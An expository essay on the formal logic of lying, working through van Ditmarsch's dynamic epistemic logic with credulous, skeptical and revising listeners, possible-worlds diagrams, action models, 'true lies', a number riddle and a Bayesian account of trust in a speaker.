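# Why lies are usually believed: prior belief, the cost of detection and computational complexity in multi-agent deception

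## What it means for a lie to be believed

Lying is saying something one believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it, though philosophers have argued over the exact definition since antiquity. Logicians study what agents, who may be people or computer programs, believe after one of them lies, given what they believed beforehand about the world and about each other. They use dynamic epistemic logic, which treats a statement as an event that turns one state of belief into another.

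How a lie changes a listener's beliefs depends on whether the listener believes it. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) illustrates the extremes with two stories. The first is the Grimm brothers' tale that gives the paper its title, in which roasted fowls fly, an anvil swims across the Rhine and a crab chases a hare running at full speed. Nobody who hears the tale considers any of this possible, so nobody believes the lies. The second is the film *The Invention of Lying*, whose characters have never encountered a lie. The hero, Mark, has 300 dollars in the bank but tells the clerk that he has 800. Her screen shows 300, but she decides that it must be wrong, apologises and pays him the 800. Later he tells his friends that he has only one arm, while gesturing with both, and they commiserate. He can assert a fact, then its negation, then the fact again, and his listeners believe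 him each time.

Real listeners believe some lies and not others. Van Ditmarsch's account of why takes up only a few sentences, in a passage on what a logician can borrow from psychology. He writes that "it is typical to be believed, and that lying is therefore the exception". His logic accordingly models the lie that succeeds unless the listener already believes the opposite. He adds that detecting lies is costly, that this is a reason for listeners to believe what they hear, and that the logician's measure of cost is computational complexity. Taken apart, the passage contains three claims:

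1. Belief is the normal response to a statement, so a lie usually succeeds.
2. Prior belief in the opposite can stop it.
3. Detecting lies is costly, and the cost is a reason to believe by default.

The claim that people normally believe what they are told is empirical, and it would be false in a population of suspicious listeners. Van Ditmarsch takes it from psychology without testing it. His logic assumes that a listener accepts any statement he can accept without contradicting himself, so its theorems cannot be evidence for the claim.

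The "therefore" in the quoted sentence is also questionable, because it does not follow from people typically believing what they hear that lying is rare. If anything, easy belief should make lying more tempting. The reverse inference is more plausible, since believing by default is sensible where lies are rare. But that argument assumes that lies are rare, which needs separate evidence.

Van Ditmarsch's logic treats one case as the exception to lies being believed: the listener already believes the opposite. Limiting the exception to prior belief is largely a modelling choice. Ordinary listeners doubt statements for many reasons, such as the speaker's interest in the matter, an earlier lie, a hesitation, or the improbability of what they hear. Belief in the logic is also all or nothing. Van Ditmarsch contrasts this with economics, where researchers attach probabilities to lying and truthful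 strategies, and he lists degrees of confidence among the things he does not model. The simplification lets him define the exception exactly. He offers three versions of the listener who hears a contradiction: a credulous agent accepts the statement and ends up with inconsistent beliefs, a skeptical agent rejects it, and a revising agent accepts it and gives up old beliefs that conflict with it.

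The explanation based on the cost of detection makes two claims: detecting a lie takes effort, and this effort is why listeners believe lies. Neither claim is part of van Ditmarsch's 2011 logic, in which agents are fully rational and compute every consequence of their beliefs without effort. In his list of limitations, he grants that less than perfect agents need effort to check new information and, when they lie, to remember whom they have told what. He calls the complexity of the main reasoning tasks "unclear" and leaves it to further research. A listener in his model believes by default because the definition of an announcement makes him do so. The explanation based on cost is a conjecture about real agents that is compatible with his formalism.

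### Lies, bluffs and truthful statements

Let *a* be the speaker, *b* the listener and *p* some proposition, for example "Mark has 800 dollars". Write B_a p for "*a* believes *p*". When *a* says *p*, van Ditmarsch distinguishes three cases by her belief at that moment:

- If she believes *p* (B_a p), the statement is truthful.
- If she believes not-*p* (B_a not-p), it is a lie.
- If she believes neither, because she is uncertain, it is a bluff.

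Any speaker with consistent beliefs falls under exactly one of these, and which one does not depend on whether *p* is true. van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, give the case of a furious husband who asks where his wife Priscilla is. You think she is at the railway station and want to protect her, so you say she is at home. She is at home, and bad things happen. What you said was true, but you lied on the definition used here. The converse case is the honest error, a false statement that the speaker believes. Augustinus (Augustine of Hippo) had already made the same distinction in *On Lying*, where he says we should judge whether a man lies by what is in his own mind, not by whether what he says is true.

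Bluffing, the least familiar of the three, is saying that *p* while believing neither *p* nor its negation. Someone who says "John is married" with no idea whether he is will not be surprised by either answer, but a liar will be surprised to learn that he is. Van Ditmarsch considered a wider definition, requiring only that the bluffer not believe *p*, which would have made every lie a bluff. He chose the narrower one because saying what you think false seems worse than, or at least different from, saying what you do not think true. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use the same belief condition but call the act "bullshit", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. They note that Frankfurt distinguished bluffing from bullshit, since a bluffer typically wants to convey something false and a bullshitter does not care whether it is false.

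None of the three definitions includes the listener's beliefs. A definition could require that the lie be believable, meaning that the listener does not already believe its negation, or that the speaker at least think it believable. Van Ditmarsch adds neither requirement, because speakers often cannot tell whether a lie is believable. He illustrates this with a riddle. Anne and Bill each have a natural number whispered to them, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3. Anne says "I know your number", which is a lie, since for all she knows Bill has 1 or 3. Bill knows that Anne has 2 or 4 and that neither would tell her his number, so he cannot believe her. But Anne could not have foreseen this. If Bill had 1, he would have thought that Anne had 0 or 2. Someone with 0 knows that the other number is 1, so Bill would have believed her and wrongly concluded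 that she had 0.

Van Ditmarsch also leaves out the intention to deceive, although he accepts that it is part of lying. For Augustinus, the liar's fault is the desire to deceive, whether or not anyone believes him. Sakama and colleagues add to their logic the condition that *a* intends *b* to believe *p*, but unlike van Ditmarsch, they do not compute how the statement then affects *b*'s beliefs. Philosophers dispute whether the intention is necessary, because some lies are so blatant that the speaker seems to expect no one to believe them. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Don't be deceived*, defend the condition by arguing that such a speaker still means to deceive an institution, such as a court.

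### Accepted, rejected, detected or excused

A listener who hears *p* judges both whether *p* is true and what the speaker believes about it. These judgments can differ, since a listener may think the speaker is sincere but mistaken. A lie therefore has four outcomes worth naming separately, rather than just success and failure.

| Outcome | Listener's belief about *p* | Listener's belief about the speaker |
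|---|---|---|
| Accepted | *p* is true | She believes *p* |
| Rejected | *p* is false | Open: she may be mistaken, bluffing or lying |
| Detected as a lie | Usually that *p* is false | She believes not-*p* |
| Taken for an honest mistake | *p* is false | She believes *p* |

In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues count a deceit as successful if the listener believes the lie after hearing it. The 2011 preprint spells out a second effect, that the listener also believes the speaker was truthful.

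Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example of a lie that the listener takes for an honest mistake. Alice and Carol both know that Bob is not a spy, but neither knows that the other knows. Alice tells Carol that Bob is a spy. Carol is sure that he is not, so she concludes that Alice is mistaken. The lie fails to change Carol's mind about Bob, but it does deceive her about Alice, because she now holds a false belief about what Alice thinks and still regards her as sincere. If Alice lies again tomorrow about something on which Carol has no opinion, today's lie will have given Carol no reason to be suspicious.

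In the number riddle, however, Bill can detect the lie. Anne made a statement about her own state of mind, and Sakama and colleagues prove that an agent with full insight into its own beliefs cannot be uncertain about what it believes, so she was not bluffing. She was not mistaken either, because Bill can work out that she has two candidates for his number and that she knows it, so she must have lied. Anne would have known that Bill could not believe her if she had a 4, but she could have hoped he would if she had a 2. van Ditmarsch remarks that this gives Bill an informal reason to think that she has 2, although the formal update for a skeptical agent changes only his beliefs about her beliefs, not his beliefs about her number.

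A person can detect a lie and still believe *p*. Suppose a salesman praises a camera he privately thinks is poor. The customer can tell that he is lying, but she believes what he said because she has read a favorable independent test of the camera.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report, from reviews of laboratory studies, that amateurs and experts alike are only slightly better than chance at telling whether someone is lying to them. Poor detection does not by itself show that listeners accept most lies, because a person who cannot judge a speaker's sincerity may still reject the statement on other grounds, as Carol did. That conclusion also requires assuming that people believe a statement when they cannot tell whether it is a lie, which repeats the claim about the default response.

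### Possible worlds and nested belief

Logicians represent beliefs like these with possible-worlds models. A model has a set of situations, called worlds, and, for each agent, links from each world to the worlds that agent considers possible there. An agent believes a statement at a world if the statement is true in every world she considers possible there.

Take Mark and a bank clerk who has not yet looked at her screen. Mark is *a*, the clerk is *b*, and *p* is again "Mark has 800 dollars". Two worlds are enough:

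```
                world w (actual)        world v
                p is false              p is true

a's links       w → w                   v → v
b's links       w → w,  w → v           v → v,  v → w
```

At the actual world *w*, Mark's only link leads back to *w*, where *p* is false, so he believes not-*p* and lies if he says *p*. The clerk's links lead to both *w* and *v*, so she believes neither *p* nor not-*p*, and the statement is believable for her. In the film, however, she has read the screen first. This removes her link from *w* to *v*, and *p* is false in the only world she still considers possible.

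The same picture also contains beliefs about beliefs, or nested beliefs. The simplest form is written B_b B_a p ("*b* believes that *a* believes *p*"). We can find what the clerk believes about Mark's beliefs by following one of her links and then one of his. In *w* he believes not-*p*, and in *v* he believes *p*. She considers both worlds possible, so she does not know which he believes, but she does believe that he knows his own balance. If she accepts his lie, only her links to *v* remain, and his link from *v* leads back to *v*. She then believes *p* and believes that he believes it.

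Van Ditmarsch tentatively suggests that a good precondition for a successful lie is that the speaker believes not-*p*, the listener considers *p* possible, and they have a common belief that the speaker knows about the matter and the listener does not. A common belief is one that both hold, both believe that both hold, and so on without end. The two-world model meets every part of van Ditmarsch's precondition, so it suits a liar about as well as any setting could.

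The example of Alice and Carol needs a richer model. After Alice's lie, Carol must consider possible a world in which Bob is not a spy but Alice believes that he is. Alice's belief is false in that world, which is not the case in *w* or *v*. Worlds must therefore differ in what agents believe as well as in the facts, and models grow quickly once agents are uncertain about one another's beliefs. Some lies are intended from the start to create a nested belief, which is a belief about what someone else believes. Sakama and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher James Mahon, in which a crime boss has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The agent knows this is false, so the boss can only hope to convince him that the boss believes it.

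People do not follow such nesting very far. Psychologists count the changes of perspective as orders of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. "The clerk believes that Mark believes *p*" is first-order, and "Amy knows that Ben knows that Amy knows about the party" is second-order. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026) cite an estimate that most participants in one set of logic puzzles reasoned only at first order. They build a logic of lying that limits the order at which each agent can reason, a limit that van Ditmarsch's models do not have.

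### Cost as computational complexity

The proposal to measure how hard a lie is to detect by computational complexity uses terms from computer science. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that fast, even if finding one may take far longer. For example, a computer can quickly check whether one combination of 50 yes-or-no facts fits a long list of conditions, but finding a combination that fits may mean searching through more than a thousand trillion of them. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Every problem in P is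 also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers think that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Two problems of this kind matter for a logic of lying. Model checking asks whether a formula is true in a given model, for instance whether the clerk believes *p* after Mark's lie. Satisfiability asks whether any model makes the formula true. Van Ditmarsch guesses that satisfiability is probably in PSPACE for his simplest logic, where an outside observer makes true or false announcements to agents in the model. Membership in PSPACE would be an upper bound, meaning that the problem is no harder than the class allows. An argument that reasoning about lies is computationally hard also needs a lower bound.

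Even a lower bound would describe only the worst case. Complexity theory counts a problem as hard if some inputs of each size are hard, and the inputs people meet in practice may be nothing like them. The puzzle about combinations of facts is, in its general form, among the hardest problems in NP, yet engineers routinely solve instances with many thousands of variables, because instances from real circuits and schedules have structure that their programs exploit. A proof that reasoning about lies is PSPACE-hard would not establish how much effort a listener spends on an ordinary lie.

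Complexity also measures only the computation needed to detect a lie, and a listener may have to investigate as well. Working out what Anne's statement implies about who believes what takes computation but no investigation, since Bill already has all the information he needs. Finding out whether Mark has 800 dollars takes almost no computation. The clerk only had to look at her screen, and she had already done so when she paid him.

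## How an accepted lie changes the listener's beliefs

Suppose the clerk has not looked at her screen and believes Mark. Van Ditmarsch works out the resulting beliefs in two stages, first with a speaker outside the model and then with a speaker who is one of its agents. The listener is a credulous agent in both stages.

### A lie from outside the model

The outside speaker knows which world is the actual one, so for this speaker lying is the same as saying something false. Van Ditmarsch compares the speaker to a god when the announcements are true and to a devil when they are false. The listeners assume every announcement is true, as if it always came from the god.

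Let φ be any statement, whether about the facts or about somebody's beliefs. When the listeners accept φ, the update deletes every link that leads to a world where φ is false. It removes no worlds. If the devil announces *p*, "Mark has 800 dollars", to a clerk who is unsure, her links change like this:

```
                world w (actual)        world v
                p is false              p is true

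before          w → w,  w → v           v → v,  v → w
after           w → v                   v → v
```

At *w*, the listener's one remaining link leads to *v*, where *p* is true, so she believes *p*. She is wrong, and the model can represent her mistake because *w* has lost its link to itself, which means she no longer considers *w*, the actual world, possible.

The better-known logic of public announcements deletes worlds instead of links, and therefore cannot represent a lie. A lie from outside the model is false in the actual world, so deleting the worlds where it is false would delete the actual world too. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of an agent who knows that *p* and tells two others that not-*p*. If the lie is modelled as an event that can only happen where not-*p* is true, the update leaves a model with no actual world.

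The other problem is that deleting worlds never creates a false belief where there was none. If nobody is wrong about anything at the start, every world has a link to itself for every agent. Each world that survives keeps this link, so everybody still considers the actual world possible. Deleting links avoids both problems. It also gives the right result for true statements, because the two methods then produce models that satisfy the same formulas.

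Van Ditmarsch writes [!φ]ψ for "after a truthful announcement of φ, ψ is true". With an inverted exclamation mark, [¡φ]ψ means "after the lie that φ, ψ is true". Two axioms govern what a listener *b* believes afterwards:

```
truthful:   [!φ] B_b ψ   ↔   ( φ      →  B_b [!φ] ψ )
lie:        [¡φ] B_b ψ   ↔   ( not-φ  →  B_b [!φ] ψ )
```

Under the axiom for lies from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, *b* believes ψ after the lie that φ if and only if, provided that φ is false, *b* believed beforehand that ψ would be true after a truthful announcement of φ. *b*'s prior belief is about a truthful announcement because a listener who accepts a lie takes it to be truthful.

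If φ and ψ are both *p*, the right-hand side of the axiom holds. Mentioning Mark's balance does not change it, so *p* is always true after a truthful announcement of *p*, and *b* believes this whatever else she believes. By the axiom, *b* therefore believes *p* after the lie.

Similar axioms cover facts, negation and conjunction. Applying the axioms repeatedly moves the announcement further inside a formula until it disappears, so any formula about beliefs after a lie is equivalent to one about the situation before the lie. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use this to prove that the axioms are complete, meaning that they can derive every valid formula of the logic.

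### One agent lies to another

When Mark is the speaker, his lie should not change his own beliefs about his balance. We can represent his statement as an outside announcement of B_a p, "Mark believes that he has 800 dollars", if he is truthful. If he is lying, this representation gives an absurd result, as van Ditmarsch shows with the same two worlds.

At *w* Mark does not believe *p*, so the announcement of B_a p is false, as a lie should be. But a public announcement deletes everyone's links to worlds where the announced statement is false, including Mark's. His only link at *w* leads back to *w*, where B_a p is false, so he loses it and considers no world possible. With no world left in which a statement could be false, he believes every statement, including both his lie that he has 800 dollars and its negation.

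Van Ditmarsch therefore gives the speaker and the listener different rules. The speaker keeps all her links. The listener keeps the links to worlds where the speaker believes φ and loses the rest. For Mark and the clerk this gives:

```
                world w (actual)        world v
                p is false              p is true

a's links       w → w                   v → v
b's links       w → v                   v → v
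```

Mark still believes not-*p*. He also believes that the clerk believes *p*, as we see by following his link from *w* and then hers, so he knows the lie worked. The clerk's link leads to *v*, where neither agent has a link to anywhere else, so she thinks *p* is common belief between them. She is wrong about his balance and about whether he was sincere, but right that he thinks she believes him.

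The axioms now need the speaker's name, and the condition for a lie becomes B_a not-φ:

```
listener:   [¡_a φ] B_b ψ   ↔   ( B_a not-φ  →  B_b [!_a φ] ψ )
speaker:    [¡_a φ] B_a ψ   ↔   ( B_a not-φ  →  B_a [¡_a φ] ψ )
```

In the listener's axiom, the lie again becomes a truthful announcement within her beliefs. In the speaker's axiom it remains a lie, because the speaker knows she is lying. This requires that she have full insight into her own beliefs. If she could believe not-φ while considering it possible that she believed φ, she would not be sure that she was lying.

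### Believing the speaker without believing the statement

The listener's rule selects worlds in which the speaker believes the statement, whether or not it is true there. After Mark says *p*, the clerk is therefore guaranteed to believe that he believes *p*, but not to believe *p* herself.

In the two-world model she does believe *p*, because Mark is right about his balance in both worlds. Add a third world, *u*, in which he has only 300 dollars but has misread a bank statement and thinks that he has 800:

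| World | Is *p* true? | What Mark believes | Possible for the clerk before | Possible for her after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (actual) | No | not-*p* | Yes | No |
| *v* | Yes | *p* | Yes | Yes |
| *u* | No | *p* | Yes | Yes |

After the lie, the clerk is sure that Mark is sincere but still unsure how much money he has. To come to believe *p*, she would also have to believe that Mark is right if he believes *p*. A lie therefore succeeds in van Ditmarsch's sense only if the listener trusts both the speaker's sincerity and the speaker's competence. With the outside speaker, trust in competence needs no separate assumption, because that speaker believes exactly what is true, and selecting worlds by the speaker's beliefs gives the same result as selecting them by the facts.

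In some settings, listeners also trust the speaker's competence. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of a witness who is asked in court whether the accused was at home with her on the evening of June 6th. Everyone assumes that she knows the answer, even though nobody can check it. Listeners don't assume that a stranger passing on a rumour knows whether it is true, so they may think him perfectly honest and still learn little from him.

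The update also gives the right result for Carol, who knew that Bob was not a spy. Once she accepts that Alice was sincere, the only worlds she considers possible are those where Alice mistakenly believes that he is one. So Carol can be credulous in the technical sense without being deceived about Bob.

### When no world is left

The clerk in the film has read her screen before Mark speaks. Her only link at *w* leads back to *w*, where *p* is false and Mark knows it. If she is a credulous agent, his lie deletes that link and she considers no world possible. She then believes every statement, including that he has 800 dollars, that he has 300, and that he has no account. Van Ditmarsch points out that the logic describing her inconsistent beliefs is itself consistent.

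For an outside speaker, van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that accepting φ makes a listener's beliefs inconsistent exactly when the listener already believed not-φ. When one agent speaks to another, the rule for deleting links makes the listener's beliefs inconsistent exactly when the listener already believed that the speaker did not believe φ. Carol's beliefs stay consistent because she thought that Alice might be mistaken, but the clerk's become inconsistent because in the two-world model Mark is never wrong about his own balance.

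Someone who wrongly believes *p* also loses every link after accepting a true announcement of not-*p*. No later statement can restore the links, because the update only deletes them.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues see their theorem as vindicating the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote in 1967 that constant political lying destroys people's sense of what is true and what is false. The theorem matches her claim only loosely. Arendt describes people who refuse to believe anything after a long campaign of lies, whereas in the logic a single contradiction leads the listener to believe everything. In both cases, the listener can no longer use belief to sort truths from falsehoods.

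The film's clerk avoids this collapse by giving up her belief that Mark has 300 dollars, which makes her a revising agent.

### Lies about what the listener believes

A listener can accept a statement about her own beliefs without ending up believing it. In an example from van Ditmarsch, it is not raining in Seville, and the listener has no idea whether it is. The speaker, who does know, tells her, "You don't know that it is raining in Seville!" In ordinary conversation this conveys both that it is raining there and that she does not know it. In the logic it is the statement "*p*, and you do not believe *p*".

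If the listener accepts the lie "it is raining, and you do not believe that it is raining", she comes to believe that it is raining. Since she has insight into her own beliefs, she can see that the second half is no longer true, so she now believes that the statement she accepted is false. This is consistent with the axiom, under which she comes to believe whatever she thinks would be true after a truthful announcement of φ. That includes φ itself if φ is a plain fact, but not if φ is "*p*, and you do not believe *p*", so van Ditmarsch counts this lie as successful if she believes *p*.

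Such sentences go back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who in 1942 discussed the oddity of saying "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2016) classifies statements by whether they are true before and after an audience accepts them. It leaves out the speaker, so it defines a lie as a false announcement.

| Before | After | Their name for it | Example |
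|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Successful | "*p*" |
| True | False | Self-refuting | "*p*, and you do not believe *p*" |
| False | True | True lie | "*p*, or you believe *p*" |
| False | False | Impossible lie | "You do not believe *p*" |

A lie can become true because the listener believes it. Suppose the outside speaker tells the unsure clerk, "Mark has 800 dollars, or you believe that he has." At *w* both halves are false. Of the worlds she considers possible, the statement is true only at *v*, so she keeps only her link to *v* and comes to believe that Mark has the money. Her belief is false, but it makes the second half of the statement true, and therefore the whole statement.

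Some other true lies are less interesting because they come true only by making the listener's beliefs inconsistent. For example, "You believe *p*", said to someone who does not, contradicts what she knows about her own mind. If she is credulous and accepts it, she loses every link to a possible world and believes everything, including *p*. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore single out true lies that the listener considered possible beforehand, because accepting those keeps her beliefs consistent.

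People tell each other lies that contradict what the listener knows about her own mind, often out of tact. Van Ditmarsch imagines two colleagues who both know that a third is getting divorced. The first also knows that the second knows, but they have never spoken about it. He opens with "You may not know that X is having a divorce", which leaves her free to keep quiet about what she knows. He is lying, and she can tell that what he said is false, but she is unlikely to call him a liar. Her beliefs also don't collapse, although a credulous agent's would. Van Ditmarsch wonders whether lies seem more innocent when they involve more layers of belief.

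Ågotnes and colleagues prove that for any infinite sequence of "true" and "false", there is a statement whose truth value follows that sequence as the speaker keeps repeating it. Their proof uses a model with two listeners, whose beliefs stay consistent throughout. The same sentence can thus be a lie the first time, true the next two times and a lie again the fourth. Such sentences are artificial, but they show that one cannot always classify a sentence about beliefs as a lie once and for all.

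In all these cases the announcement changes only beliefs. Lies can also come true because people act on them. Ågotnes and colleagues describe two friends who hesitate about going to a party. Someone falsely tells each of them in private that the other is going, so both go. The researchers represent this by adding to the model a separate step that changes the facts.

### The three-point action model

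The rules for speaker and listener may look arbitrary, but they also follow from a picture of what each agent thinks has just happened. Van Ditmarsch draws this picture as an action model with three events, or points. Each event has a condition that a world must meet for the event to happen there, and for each agent the model specifies which event it thinks is taking place:

| What happens | Condition | What the speaker thinks is happening | What the listener thinks is happening |
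|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful statement of φ | She believes φ | Truthful statement | Truthful statement |
| Lie that φ | She believes not-φ | Lie | Truthful statement |
| Bluff that φ | She believes neither | Bluff | Truthful statement |

The model of the new beliefs pairs each world with each event that can happen there. An agent has a link from one pair to another if it had a link from the first world to the second and, when the first event happens, it thinks the second may be happening.

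In Mark's case the lie can happen at *w* and the truthful statement at *v*, so the new worlds are (*w*, lie) and (*v*, truthful). The clerk gets a link from (*w*, lie) to (*v*, truthful), because she had a link from *w* to *v* and takes a lie for a truthful statement. She gets no link from (*w*, lie) to itself, because she never thinks a lie is happening. Mark does have that link. The result is the same diagram as before.

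Bluffs change the listener's beliefs in the same way. In one of van Ditmarsch's examples, the listener starts out considering it possible that the speaker believes *p*, believes not-*p* or is unsure. The speaker is unsure, and *p* is false. She says *p* anyway, and the listener comes to believe it, while she remains unsure. The listener would have ended up with the same belief if the speaker had been lying or truthful.

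The listener accepts the lie because every entry in the last column of the table is "truthful statement". Those entries are an assumption, and nothing else in the model explains why a listener should take a lie for a truthful statement. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge that they model what happens to beliefs after the listener has decided to accept a statement and leave out the decision itself.

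If the listener is assumed to know that the speaker may be lying, the same words can leave his beliefs unchanged. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues analyse a simplified version of Liar's Dice, in which one player bets on heads, tosses a coin and looks at it without showing it to her opponent. She then either admits defeat or announces heads and raises the stake, and he either gives up or challenges her. Both know that the rules allow her to lie. In their logical model, he considers heads and tails equally possible both before and after she announces heads.

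That goes too far in the other direction, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge. By their calculation, her best strategy is to announce heads whenever the coin shows heads, and also a third of the time when it shows tails. An opponent who knows this and hears "heads" should put the chance of heads at three in four. He has learned something even though he knows she sometimes lies, but a logic in which he can only accept or ignore her statement cannot express how much.

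## How prior belief in the opposite blocks a lie

The opponent in Liar's Dice has no opinion about the coin when he hears "heads". But a listener who already believes the opposite of what she hears can keep her beliefs consistent by rejecting the statement, as van Ditmarsch's skeptical agent does, or by giving up old beliefs so that she can accept it, as his revising agent does.

### The skeptical agent

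A skeptical agent tests whether a statement is believable before accepting it. For a listener *b* and a statement φ, the rule is:

```
b considers φ possible    →   b accepts φ, as a credulous agent would
b believes not-φ          →   b goes on believing not-φ
```

Suppose the bank clerk is skeptical. If she has already read on her screen that Mark has 300 dollars when he claims to have 800, she rejects his claim and he leaves without the money. If she hasn't looked yet, she believes him. Ågotnes and colleagues note that the logic treats reading a text like hearing an announcement. When she then sees 300 on the screen, she rejects that figure because she already believes he has 800, and she pays him. The clerk in the film also pays Mark, but gives up an earlier belief to do so.

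The rule does not depend on whether φ is true, so it blocks true statements that contradict the hearer's beliefs as well as lies. Suppose the bank has made an error and Mark really does have 800 dollars. He says so, but the clerk believes her screen and turns him away. In the logic, he cannot convince her later either, because she has no link left to a world where he has the money. In practice, a customer would come back with a receipt, and the clerk would probably look at it.

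If a skeptical agent starts with no opinion and hears two contradictory statements, she believes whichever comes first. This favours a liar who speaks first, because the listener then believes the lie and rejects any correction that contradicts it.

A listener who rejects a lie may still not recognise it as one. Carol's belief about Bob was enough for her to reject Alice's lie, but to detect it she would also have needed to believe that Alice knew the truth about him. People often have no idea what a speaker knows, so a liar who isn't believed may face no consequences and can try again.

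### The revising agent

A revising agent ranks worlds by how plausible she finds them and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. She also keeps the less plausible worlds, so she can change her mind without her beliefs becoming inconsistent. She ranks the events that may have just taken place in the same way. In van Ditmarsch's version, she assumes that a speaker is truthful if possible, bluffing if not, and lying only if both are ruled out.

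The latest statement overrides old beliefs only if the ranking of events counts for more than the ranking of worlds. One of the three worlds from the previous section is *u*, where Mark has misread a bank statement. The clerk has read her screen and finds *w* the most plausible world. Then Mark says that he has 800.

| World | What Mark has just done there | Does he have 800 dollars? | Her new ranking |
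|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | Told the truth | Yes | First or second |
| *u* | Made an honest mistake | No | First or second |
| *w* | Lied | No | Last |

The clerk now ranks world *w* last because Mark would be lying there. She ranks *v* and *u* relative to each other as she did before. The film's clerk evidently thinks that the bank's computer is more likely to be wrong than a customer, so she ranks *v* first and pays. A clerk who thinks that customers misread their statements more often than computers fail would rank *u* first. She would still believe that Mark has 300 dollars and would think he was being honest. So even a listener who always believes the speaker is sincere can keep her own view of *p*, provided she can imagine the speaker being wrong.

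Bluffing matters when she is certain that Mark does not believe *p*, perhaps because she knows he never checks his account. She then assumes he is guessing.

This listener suspects a lie only after every more charitable explanation has failed, so she will rarely catch a liar. She also believes whoever spoke last, if she trusts the speakers to know what they are talking about. This is why Mark's friends can believe him when he states a fact, then when he denies it, and again when he restates it. Her trying charitable explanations first is an assumption, like the credulous agent's assumption that every statement is truthful. Reversing the order would still leave her open to deception, because she would come to believe the opposite of whatever a well-informed speaker told her, and anyone who noticed this could mislead her by telling the truth.

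### Anne, Bill and the two numbers

In the number riddle, prior belief blocks one lie and lets another through. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, which we can write as (2,3). The possibilities that matter form a chain, in which the name on each line is that of the player who cannot tell the two neighbouring pairs apart:

```
(0,1) —Bill— (2,1) —Anne— (2,3) —Bill— (4,3) —Anne— (4,5) — ...
```

Only at the left end, where Anne has 0, does either player know the other's number from the start.

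If Anne and Bill are both truthful, they can solve the riddle by talking. Anne says she does not know Bill's number, which rules out (0,1). Bill says he does not know hers, which rules out (2,1), because if he had 1 he would now know she had 2. Anne is left with (2,3) and says she knows. If she had 4, she would still not know whether Bill had 3 or 5, so now Bill knows her number too.

The chain also shows why Bill rejects Anne's opening lie, "I know your number." Her statement is true only at (0,1), which he does not consider possible. Whether his prior belief protects him depends on his own number, which Anne has not seen.

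Van Ditmarsch also considers a conversation in which Bill lies. Anne truthfully says that she does not know his number, and he falsely replies, "I know your number."

1. With (0,1) already ruled out, Bill's statement would be true only at (2,1).
2. Anne considers (2,1) and (2,3) possible, so the statement is believable for her. She accepts it and concludes that Bill has 1.
3. She announces "I know your number." She believes this, so it is a truthful statement, but it is false. She has made an honest mistake.
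4. Bill works out which Anne could have said this. If she had 4, she would have known that he had 3 or 5, and that with either number he could not know hers. She would have rejected his lie and would still not know his number. So she has 2.

Bill now knows Anne's number, so his earlier lie has become true. In the "true lies" of Ågotnes and colleagues, the listener's belief is enough to make the statement true. Here Bill also needed Anne's answer, because her false belief about his number revealed her own number. He took a risk, because Anne would have caught the lie if her number had been 4.

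### Lies and mistakes in a game with known rules

Bill can be sure that Anne's opening statement was a lie because they have common knowledge of the rules: both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. He can therefore list the numbers Anne might have and rule out an honest mistake in each case. Carol cannot be sure that Alice lied, because she does not know what Alice has heard about Bob, or from whom, and so cannot list the possibilities in the same way.

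Outside games, people are in nearly the same position as Bill when they can tell what a speaker must know. For example, if a man gives the wrong answer when asked whether he is married, few listeners will think he forgot.

Even in the riddle, the rules separate lies from mistakes only until somebody believes a lie. After Bill deceives Anne, she makes a false claim about what she knows, this time by mistake. Bill can recognise the mistake because he knows he caused it.

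### Prior belief and trust in degrees

The skeptical agent treats a belief it is slightly confident in the same way as one it is nearly certain of. Under Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief from evidence, the effect of a prior belief depends on how confidently it is held.

Suppose the speaker knows whether *p* is true. With probability 0.9 she is honest and says *p* only if it is true. Otherwise she says *p* regardless. If *p* is true, the listener is bound to hear *p*. If *p* is false, the listener hears it only from the dishonest kind of speaker, so with probability 0.1. Let π be the listener's prior, meaning the probability he gave to *p* beforehand. After hearing *p*:

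```
belief in p            =        π / ( π + 0.1 × (1 − π) )
trust in the speaker   =  0.9 × π / ( π + 0.1 × (1 − π) )
```

Trust here is the probability that the speaker is honest. The listener is ten times as likely to hear *p* if it is true as if it is false, so hearing it multiplies the odds on *p* by ten. A listener with a prior of 0.5 ends up with odds of 10 to 1, a belief of 0.91. A listener with a prior of 0.01 starts with odds of 1 to 99 and ends up with 10 to 99, a belief of 0.09. After hearing the statement, a listener thinks *p* is more likely than not only if his prior was above 1 in 11.

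His trust in the speaker also falls, from 0.9 to 0.82 with the prior of 0.5, and from 0.9 to 0.08 with the prior of 0.01. The second drop is larger because, although both explanations are unlikely, a dishonest speaker (1 in 10) is much more likely than *p* (1 in 100). The skeptical agent corresponds to a prior of zero, which stays at zero because updating only multiplies it.

This listener ends up almost certain that he is dealing with a dishonest speaker, which is not how Carol reacted. The calculation so far assumes that honest speakers are never wrong. If they sometimes are, the results change considerably:

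| Prior belief in *p* | How often honest speakers are wrong | Belief in *p* afterwards | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | Never | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 1 time in 20 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 1 time in 5 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

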